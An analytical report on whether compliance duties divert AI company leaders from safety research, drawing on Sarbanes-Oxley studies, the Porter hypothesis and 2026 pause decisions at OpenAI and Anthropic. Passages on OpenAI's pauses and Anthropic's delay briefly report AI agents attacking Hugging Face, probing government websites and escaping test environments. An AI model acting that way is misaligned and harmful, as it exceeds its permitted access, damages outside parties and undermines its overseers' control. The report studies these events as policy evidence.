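A company can pass compliance work to lawyers, new hires and AI agents, but it has only one chief executive and one chief scientist. A few senior people decide how much compute the safety team gets, whether a worrying test result delays a launch and which research projects continue after a reorganisation. If legal duties take up the time they would have spent on those decisions, research could suffer even while safety headcount grows.

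Compliance may draw leaders' attention away from safety research because a report to a regulator has a due date and a penalty for missing it, while an open research question has neither. A busy executive can, without breaking any rule, indefinitely put off asking whether a model's written reasoning reflects the real reasons for its behavior.

### A model of divided effort

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, published by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, sets out economists' standard model of this problem. An employer wants an employee to do two tasks but sees only the results, which depend partly on luck. Paying for results makes the employee work harder, but it also exposes the employee to bad luck, for which a cautious employee wants compensation. The noisier the measure, the more this compensation costs, so the employer ties less pay to that measure. If the employer can't measure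 a task at all, the employee does it only out of interest or conscience.

Raising the reward for the measurable task can then reduce or increase effort on the other one, depending on how the two interact. Suppose an executive spends x hours a week on compliance and y hours on research questions. The personal cost of one more hour, in tiredness and neglected work, is:

Compliance: x + gy

Research: y + gx

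The tasks compete if g is positive, because time spent on one makes the other more burdensome, and complement each other if g is negative. The executive adds hours to each task until the burden of another hour equals its reward, which may be money, reputation, interest in the work or avoiding trouble.

Suppose g is 0.5 and an hour on either task brings a reward of 6. The executive adds hours to each task until the hours on that task, plus g times the hours on the other, equal its reward. That means 4 hours on each, since 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. A new law with penalties then raises the reward for compliance to 9 and leaves research at 6. The executive moves to 8 hours on compliance and 2 on research (8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9, and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6). Research time falls from 4 hours to 2, although the executive values research as much as before.

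If g is −0.5, an hour on compliance makes research easier, perhaps because the executive learns from incident reports which questions matter. The same increase of 3 in the reward for compliance then raises research from 4 hours to 6. In the table, the starting rewards are 6, 4 and 2 so that the executive begins with the same hours in every row.

| How the tasks interact | Compliance hours, before and after | Research hours, before and after |
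|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| No interaction (g = 0) | 4 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| They complement each other (g = −0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 6 |

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employee's tasks compete for attention, the employer should weaken the reward for the measurable one, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary. A company can't weaken a statutory penalty, but it can raise the reward for research, such as by promoting people for it. It can also follow their other suggestion and put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones in different jobs, which is a good reason not to make the head of alignment responsible for regulatory filings. But this doesn't separate the tasks at the top of the company, where both jobs report to the same few people.

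The example leaves out the other things chief executives do, such as raising money, reviewing products and meeting customers. If the time they spend on a regulator's report comes out of a product review, safety research loses none of their attention.

### How issues reach a leader

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the management scholar William Ocasio argued instead that a firm's actions depend on which issues its decision-makers notice, and that this depends on the meetings they attend and the reports they receive. Two equally conscientious chief executives may behave differently if one gets a weekly summary of incidents and the other gets only the launch schedule.

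A law can give safety staff a channel to company leaders. California requires large developers to report staff's anonymous safety concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The White House accord's signatories aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, and American financial law goes further by making executives personally answerable for their company's accounts. If a company's board never discussed safety, a duty like these puts the safety team on the agenda and gives directors a reason to listen. But the board may then discuss only what the law covers, and a researcher with a question outside the company's framework could find no time left for it.

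OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have kept their legal documents separate from the ones their leaders use. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law shortly before the law took effect, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies, describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. In May 2026 OpenAI published its own legal framework and said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A thin legal document probably takes little of a leader's time and so displaces little research, but it also gives safety staff little to appeal to.

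Voluntary rules can distort attention too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have required a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

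### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

Both companies' leaders made costly safety decisions in the second half of 2026 and explained them in public, which allows a rough test of their motives. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives two parts to the explanation. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, although the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pause at that level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

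A written rule therefore did get leaders' attention, but OpenAI had written that rule for itself. The law may have helped a little. California's law obliges OpenAI to follow its legal framework, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, so ignoring the threshold could have carried some legal risk. The European Commission was also due to gain its enforcement powers that month. But neither reason in Fortune's account was legal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

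Staff were also pressing their employers. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. By 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked this discussion to resignations, former researchers' public warnings and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. OpenAI was also short of compute and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have made a slower pace easier to accept.

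The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed another incident, in which the company's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* recounts. On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its own researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That is fairly good evidence that safety staff could get leaders to listen without citing a law. But the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, so the company also had a political reason to look careful.

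On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star" and set out interim guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. 卜 describes the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The team in charge of a run writes the safety argument, and someone from another team writes a dissenting report to which the first team must reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

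These rules make safety a direct concern of company leaders, who have the least attention to spare. The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case and any incidents in performance reviews, which in Holmström and Milgrom's terms raises the reward for safety work. But leaders may concentrate on producing a document that passes. OpenAI reduces this risk by requiring experiments after a serious incident. Researchers might remove part of the training to see whether the bad behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it recurs. These experiments produce new knowledge as well as evidence for the document, so compliance and research complement each other.

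No law in force required any of this, and some of OpenAI's later decisions cast doubt on how long leaders' attention will last. One of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but a leader's veto is of little use if staff are afraid to report what would justify it. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing.

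Altman had also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay

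According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said in August that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its 186-page risk report. Within a month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do.

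The attack alone can't explain the change, because it happened in July, before Anthropic said that it had no need to pause. Since then, METR had published its investigation of the attack on 26 August, and the essay links to it. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had also resigned, warning publicly that AI could be out of control by the end of the following year. Amodei doesn't name the resignation as a reason. METR's careful outside investigation may have done more to change his mind than the company's own report, but the published record isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the resignation.

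On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic "undertook it proactively". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A commenter on that post who read the full essay said the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. If so, safety research grew because leaders chose to move people, and no compliance duty was among their stated reasons.

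Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the 14-day wait would do more, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called even Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate". These objections concern the size of the measures. Even if a six-week delay slowed capabilities very little, it could still give the alignment team six more weeks before a deadline.

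Others questioned the motive. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, with control of Congress about to change. Much of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, one of them on standards for AI auditors. Both companies' leaders may have acted partly with future laws in mind. If so, regulation affected their attention, but not through compliance work.

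In their own accounts, OpenAI cites incidents, and Anthropic cites faster AI progress and an incident at a rival. Pressure from staff and the public also fits the timing at both companies. Laws already in force have the least support as an explanation. The companies' stated reasons are weak evidence, though, because a company looks better saying it acted from conscience than saying its lawyers insisted.

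### What would count as evidence

Board agendas, minutes and executives' calendars from before and after a law took effect would be the most direct evidence. A researcher could count the hours that leaders spent on legal filings and on open safety questions, and check which other topics got less time. The researcher could also look at how many concerns safety staff took to executives, how long they waited for an answer and how often they got what they asked for. Frontier developers do not normally publish such records.

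Management researchers often measure executives' attention by counting words in letters to shareholders. Theresa Cho and Donald Hambrick (2006) did this for American airlines and found that the letters focused more on entrepreneurial concerns after deregulation in 1978. Anthropic is now a listed company and will have to publish annual reports, so researchers could soon use the same method there. However, its lawyers will edit every sentence, and there are no earlier annual reports for comparison.

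The little internal evidence that has come out is about the pace of AI development rather than regulation. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post in a small newsletter, quotes the memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced the merger of safety and research in July. Chen wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" and attributed this to faster training and shorter release cycles.

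## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did to research spending and risk-taking

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made compliance a personal duty of American chief executives, so its effects help show whether legal duties turn leaders away from research. Congress passed it in July 2002 to make company accounts reliable, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Economists have argued ever since about whether, as a side effect, it led companies to do less research and avoid risky projects.

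Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that the company's financial statements are accurate. Wilful violations of the Act can bring criminal charges. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion, a step called attestation. Managers who find a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error through, may not describe the controls as effective.

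Compliance work takes money and staff time that a company might have spent on research. It may also make risky projects more dangerous for the executives who approve them. A new line of research brings unfamiliar contracts and costs, which the existing controls may not cover. If the company has to disclose a material weakness, its share price may fall and shareholders may sue. But investors who trust the accounts may provide money on better terms, which makes research cheaper to fund. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

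### What compliance cost

In 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued new guidance to managers and approved a less demanding auditing standard. SEC economists surveyed finance executives in the winter of 2008–09 to see whether costs had fallen (SEC 2009). The table shows the executives' answers. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

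| Average yearly cost of Section 404 | Before the 2007 reforms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies complying with both parts (mean) | $2.87 million | $2.33 million |
| The same companies (median) | $1.19 million | $1.04 million |
| Those among them with a float under $75 million (mean) | $769,000 | $690,000 |
| Companies complying with part (a) only (mean) | $425,000 | $336,000 |

The declines in the last two rows are not statistically significant. At companies complying with both parts, employees' time was the largest cost and could exceed half the total. These figures are rough because staff and software usually serve other purposes too. A frontier developer would have the same difficulty estimating the cost of its safety framework.

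Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to a 2006 government report described in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, cites a 2023 survey in which companies with over $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million a year on internal compliance, or less than 0.02 percent of revenue, before audit fees. The report also tracks 98 companies that had grown too large for an exemption from the audit of controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it.

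Compliance costs can also rise while the rules stay the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member said this happened because the board that inspects auditors was demanding more documentation. The board's officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007. Illinois's annual safety audits could become more expensive in the same way.

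### American firms against British and Canadian ones

The best-known evidence that the Act discouraged risk is *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010). It used a large sample of listed companies from 1994 to 2006 to compare American firms with British and Canadian ones that had no American listing and so were outside the Act. After 2002 the American firms cut their investment (capital spending plus research and development) relative to the foreign firms. They also held more cash, and their share prices fluctuated less, which suggests that they were taking fewer risks.

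The changes were larger at big firms and at firms that had spent heavily on research. Bargeron and colleagues attribute this to controls being harder to document and test in a complex firm whose work depends on specialised knowledge. Frontier developers fit that description very well, so if the result holds, it is more worrying for them than the cost figures are.

Bargeron and colleagues acknowledged that something else peculiar to the United States might explain the change, though they knew of nothing that did. Dey (2010) called their analysis careful in *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a discussion in the same journal, but urged caution because the question is hard to answer and similar studies have the same difficulty. Congress passed the Act shortly after the technology bubble burst, the 2001 recession and the September 11 attacks, and at about the same time as new stock exchange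 rules.

Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, re-examined the comparison and found that the American decline had begun in 1999. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because no company in 1999 could have been preparing for a law that Congress wrote in response to scandals in 2001 and 2002. The end of the technology boom is a plausible alternative explanation, since it would have hit research-heavy American firms hardest, which is part of the pattern that Bargeron and colleagues found. A conference paper, *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Innovation* (2016), reports that American companies' patenting also declined after the Act, but the same objection applies even more strongly to a before-and-after comparison.

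### Firms on either side of $75 million

The SEC phased in Section 404 by company size, which created a natural experiment within the United States. Companies with a public float of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed compliance for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the audit of controls. A company with a float of $80 million has much in common with one at $70 million, and both went through the same recession.

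Gao and Zhang (2019), in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, used this threshold and found that firms that had to comply produced significantly fewer patents than those that did not. Their patents also received fewer citations, a common measure of how useful an invention is to later inventors. The effect was stronger at firms that had trouble raising money or faced a high risk of lawsuits. Gao and Zhang concluded that the Act imposed real costs on the economy by making companies less innovative.

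Albuquerque and Zhu used the same threshold and found no such harm. They studied 455 small firms from 2002 to 2005, comparing those just above $75 million in 2002, which had to comply, with those just below, which were exempt. Investment rose more at the complying firms, and there was no sign that they held extra cash or had steadier share prices. They also obtained larger bank loans with less collateral. Firms that had trouble raising money increased their investment more than others did, perhaps because better accounts reassured lenders.

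Boston University's *When regulation doesn't throttle risk-taking* (2018) recounts that Albuquerque doubted from the start that a chief executive would give up a valuable project over paperwork. The argument is reasonable when applied to the cost of compliance, since a good product is worth far more than an audit fee. It is less convincing when applied to liability, because the executive who certifies the accounts bears the legal risk personally, while shareholders receive most of the gain from a successful project.

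### Why the threshold studies disagree

The two pairs of economists may disagree partly because they measured different things. Albuquerque and Zhu added research spending to capital spending, so a company that bought more equipment and did less research could appear to have increased its investment. Gao and Zhang counted patents, which can fall while research spending stays level if scientists and engineers lose time to other work. Patent counts can also fall if a company invents as much as before but files for fewer patents.

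Albuquerque and Zhu's data end in 2005, after two years of compliance at most, and research budgets may take longer than that to respond. In Koski's study of European privacy law, drug companies' research spending showed no significant fall until the third year. But Sarbanes-Oxley compliance was most expensive in its first two years, before the 2007 reforms, so an effect that worked through cost should have shown up quickly.

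Exempt firms are also an imperfect comparison group, because the exemption can change how they behave. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that it gave some firms a reason to stay small. A firm can hold down its float by investing less or by returning cash to shareholders. Suppose firms above the threshold raise their yearly investment from $10 million to $11 million. Firms below it would have done the same, but keep theirs at $10 million to remain exempt. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that compliance raised investment by $1 million, even though the firms that complied invested what they would have invested anyway.

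Albuquerque and Zhu answer that they sorted firms by their float in 2002, when nobody knew about the threshold. But a firm remained exempt only if its float was also below $75 million in 2003 and 2004. Firms that grew quickly lost the exemption, so the ones still exempt in 2005 were probably slower-growing than average. This could explain some of the extra investment they found above the threshold. It can't easily explain Gao and Zhang's result, because if the exempt firms in that sample were also holding back, compliance reduced patenting by more than the estimate.

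The two studies contradict each other on firms that had trouble raising money, unless those firms spent more and patented less. Their findings on litigation risk are consistent. Gao and Zhang found the largest falls in patenting at firms with a high risk, and Albuquerque and Zhu found that firms with a low risk increased their investment more. This suggests that fear of liability contributed more to any lost research than audit costs did.

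Gu and Zhang (2017), in *The impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate innovation*, studied a different part of the law, its rules on boards. They found that patents and citations per patent rose when the reforms brought independent directors onto company boards, especially where a long-serving chief executive had faced little supervision. The law can therefore encourage research through its rules on boards while discouraging it through its rules on controls, and a study of one part is weak evidence about the other.

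| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargeron and colleagues | American firms with British and Canadian ones | Capital and research spending | Fell |
| Gao and Zhang | Firms that had to comply with Section 404 with exempt ones | Patents and citations | Fell |
| Albuquerque and Zhu | Small firms just above and below the $75 million float | Capital and research spending | Rose |
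| Gu and Zhang | Firms by changes in board supervision | Patents and citations per patent | Rose |

The evidence from removing the requirement is weaker. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies from the audit of controls for up to five years, and GAO cites a study finding that the savings allowed companies to invest more in research. When the SEC was considering a wider exemption, small biotechnology firms said they would also put the savings into research. One expected to save about $1 million in 2020. These firms were asking for the exemption, so they had an incentive to name a popular use for the money. The claim is still believable for a small company with no product to sell, where $1 million would pay several scientists.

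In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require audits of controls only at companies whose float has been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, calculates that about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would be exempt. If adopted, the plan would provide a much larger test. If Gao and Zhang are right, patenting should recover at the companies that stop paying for the audits.

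### What carries over to frontier developers

The fixed cost of compliance matters much less to a frontier developer than to a biotechnology start-up. The $1.8 million that the largest firms spend on internal compliance with Section 404 is about 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Albuquerque and Zhu argue that their results cast doubt on any harm to larger firms, because small firms should suffer most.

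That inference is sound for fixed costs but doubtful for liability, which may weigh more on the leaders of large firms. Albuquerque and Zhu's *Online Appendix* (2018) reports that, before Section 404 took effect, a standard rise in the riskiness of a company's shares added about $8,000 to the average chief executive's wealth in their sample. In other economists' sample of much larger firms, it added about $70,000. A law that makes executives more cautious has more room to reduce risk-taking at companies that had been paying them to take risks.

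Hillier, McColgan and Tsekeris (2021), in *How did the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affect managerial incentives?*, examined 7,747 acquisitions by 1,908 American companies between 1993 and 2010. Before the Act, executives with more share-based pay tended to make acquisitions that increased their company's risk. Afterwards the link weakened, mostly because executives responded less to their stock options. The change also improved shareholders' long-term returns and the companies' productivity, so some of the risks that executives stopped taking had probably been bad. Regulation of AI could likewise help by making companies more cautious about launching products, but it would do harm if it made them more cautious about starting safety experiments.

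The state AI laws put less pressure on individuals than Sarbanes-Oxley does, because their fines fall on the company and are capped at $3 million. But a reporting duty can still discourage research that might turn up something to report. Just as a finance chief may avoid a project that could expose a material weakness, an AI company's lawyers might prefer that nobody search old logs too thoroughly. California's law reduces this danger by excluding deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, but the exclusion doesn't cover deception found in records of ordinary use. Being so close to what the AI laws regulate could therefore hurt safety research as well as help it.

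Work on internal controls is the closest equivalent of safety work under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the law probably increased it. In the SEC's 2009 survey, 73 percent of respondents said Section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48 percent said it had improved the company's ability to prevent and detect fraud. Most of those who compared the costs with the benefits still thought the costs were greater. Better controls resemble an AI developer's logs and monitoring more than its alignment research, because a company can install them without learning anything new about how fraud works.

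It is also unclear how much the outside audit of controls added. From 2014 to 2016, small companies exempt from the audit had to make material corrections to their accounts at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, about the same as the 2.7 percent for mid-sized companies that paid for it. Newly listed companies, which were also exempt, had a higher rate of 4 percent, but they were younger and less experienced. A 2023 study cited by GAO found that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had warned about the controls in 34 percent of cases. In the rest, they had approved the controls and revised their opinion only after the problem became public.

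## The Porter hypothesis that regulation stimulates innovation

Few studies of privacy and accounting law measured research on the problem the law addressed. Economists have done this many times for environmental law, by tracking companies' spending on pollution research and their patent filings on cleaner technology. Much of that work tests the Porter hypothesis, named after Michael Porter of Harvard Business School. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed environmental rules can prompt companies to innovate, and that the innovation can cover part or all of the cost of complying.

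Porter and van der Linde reasoned that pollution is often a form of waste. A factory that lets solvent escape into the air has paid for it, and a limit on emissions gives its managers a reason to look for the leak. A rule also makes investment in cleaner technology less risky and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing. They accepted that innovation can't always cover the cost of complying, especially in the first years, before companies have learned much.

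In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer divided the hypothesis into three versions, which researchers have since tested separately. The last column gives an AI counterpart for each version.

| Version | Claim about pollution | Counterpart for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rules lead companies to do more of some kinds of innovation, usually on the regulated problem | Legal duties lead developers to do more research on the risks those duties cover |
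| Narrow | Flexible rules, which set a result and leave the method open, do this better than prescriptive ones | A duty to control a risk by any method leads to more research than a list of required tests |
| Strong | The company ends up more profitable | The developer earns back more than compliance costs, perhaps through more reliable products |

Suppose that meeting a new rule with existing equipment would cost a factory $5 million a year. The factory instead spends $1 million a year developing a cleaner process, which costs $2 million a year to run and saves $1.5 million a year in materials, for a net cost of $1.5 million. The weak version holds because the rule led to research, and the new process cut the cost of compliance by 70 percent. The strong version fails because the factory is still worse off than it was without the rule. The strong version would hold if the process saved more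 than $3 million a year in materials.

### Why companies would leave money on the table

Economists objected that if the cleaner process saved that much, a profit-seeking company would have adopted it without a law. They compared such savings to a $10 bill lying on the ground, which someone would already have picked up. Porter replied that the objection rests on a "Panglossian belief that firms always make optimal choices".

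*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews two decades of research and gives several explanations for why companies might miss profitable changes. A manager may keep postponing a project whose costs come before its benefits. Managers who know more than their bosses about a new technology may exaggerate its cost to get a bigger budget. Companies may also hold back because rivals would copy whatever they developed. These explanations don't show that regulators are better than managers at finding savings, but Porter argued that a rule can spread information about what works and make managers look for savings.

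The objection applies only to the strong version. Under the weak version, a company spends money to reduce a cost that the law created, as economists would expect. The weak version is also more relevant to AI safety, where the amount of research matters more than developers' profits. But a similar objection applies to the weak version, because a law adds nothing if it prompts only safety research that was already worth funding. The best reason to expect a law to do more is probably that rivals can copy safety research, which weakens each developer's incentive to fund it.

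### How much innovation the rules produced

The weak version has good support, although the measured effects are often small. Jaffe and Palmer found that when American industries' pollution control costs rose by 10 percent, their total research spending rose by about 1.5 percent, but they found no significant effect on total patents. Later researchers who counted only environmental patents usually found an increase. David Popp, for example, found a very large rise in patents on pollution control equipment after the United States, Germany and Japan introduced strict limits on sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

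More recent surveys of the literature reach similar conclusions. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined the 84 most cited papers on the hypothesis from 2016 to 2022. Those papers confirmed the weak version most often, and rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often than the weak one. Highly cited papers are not a random sample, so the weak version's true record may be less favourable. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah), a review published by the UK's Innovation and Research Caucus in November 2025, described the effect on green innovation as positive and moderate. It also warned that most studies cover established industries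 and look at one type of rule at a time, with little on emerging sectors. The findings may therefore not carry over to frontier AI.

Evidence for the strong version is mixed. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that felt more pressure from regulation innovated more, and that innovation improved their business performance, but regulation also hurt performance directly, and by a larger amount. In an earlier study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, Lanoie and colleagues found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but that gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss. Studies that allow no time for innovation may therefore be too pessimistic. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) also supports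 the strong version, using the exports of OECD countries from 1990 to 2020, but a country's exports can grow while many of its regulated companies lose money.

### Flexible rules and prescriptive ones

American sulphur dioxide policy is a well-known example used to support the narrow version. Under the old rules, power plants had to remove 70 or 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke, depending on the coal they burned, and had no reason to improve their scrubbers, the devices that remove it, beyond that. A 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable allowances, so each extra tonne a plant removed saved it money. Companies improved their scrubbers, blended fuels and bought coal with less sulphur. Compliance cost much less than experts had projected, though it was still a net cost. The law also showed that a rule can change who in a company pays attention to a problem, as responsibility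 passed from engineers and chemists to senior finance executives, who treated the allowances as assets.

Studies of cars have found similar results. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp 2019), a review of a decade of research, describes work by Crabb and Johnson on American patents for fuel-efficient cars. A 10 percent rise in oil prices increased these patents by about 2.4 percent, while fuel economy standards had no effect. Aghion and colleagues studied carmakers worldwide and found that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices increased patents on electric, hybrid and similar vehicles by nearly 10 percent, while emissions rules had little effect.

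Comparisons across countries are much less consistent. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, used an OECD index that scores the strictness of environmental policy from 0 to 6. A one-point rise in the score for taxes and emissions trading was associated with about 37 percent more company spending on environmental research (roughly 6 to 76 percent, based on the standard error). Stricter limits and standards had no significant effect. The sample is small, with 176 observations from 14 countries between 1990 and 2015, and excludes the United States, Germany and Japan.

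Three of the five earlier studies that Herzer lists found the reverse, that standards were associated with more green patents and market-based rules were not. Herzer attributes this to their measures. The older version of the index counted subsidised prices for clean electricity as a market-based rule and government research funding as a non-market one. The patent counts also included inventions from public laboratories, which have no emissions costs to reduce. These criticisms are reasonable, but Herzer's own data are too limited to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues say their 58 papers support the narrow version, but they also found that command-and-control (prescriptive) rules increased green innovation most consistently.

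Results depend heavily on how researchers measure innovation. Patents capture new products better than new processes, and most have little commercial value. Spending reflects effort but does not measure results, and companies rarely break it down by subject. Popp cites a test in which Bruns and Kalthaus applied the patent search methods of 51 papers to solar energy and got 306 different counts, the largest 243 times the smallest. When they used these counts to repeat two earlier studies, the direction of the policy effects stayed the same but their size varied. Anyone who counts AI safety papers will face the same problem in deciding which ones qualify.

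### Whether induced research displaced other research

Even a large rise in environmental research could come at the expense of a company's other projects. Climate economists have had to assume whether it does. William Nordhaus built a model with a fixed supply of researchers, so new energy research fully displaced other research, and found that the new research made little difference to welfare. Buonanno and colleagues assumed that the two kinds of research help each other and found a larger benefit. People who disagree about AI compliance differ over much the same assumption.

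In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) tried to measure how much energy research displaces other research. They first compared 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997. When companies' total spending on energy research rose, industries that did little of it, such as food, did not cut their own research budgets. Within the industries that did a lot of energy research, the results suggested displacement but were very imprecise.

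Popp and Newell then examined individual companies, using patents filed between 1970 and 1999 because companies do not report research spending by subject. At 31 companies with alternative energy patents, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent on something else. Patents also rose with sales, a sign that these companies had more good ideas than money to pursue them. At 13 companies working on car technology, they did not detect any displacement of other patents. The car companies were larger and probably less short of cash, but the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a real effect.

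The one-for-one figure is fragile because it was statistically significant only when Popp and Newell controlled for each year separately. They also warned that some of the variables they used to isolate cause from effect were weak. The study is only indirect evidence about regulation, because energy prices drove much of the boom in alternative energy research, particularly in the 1970s.

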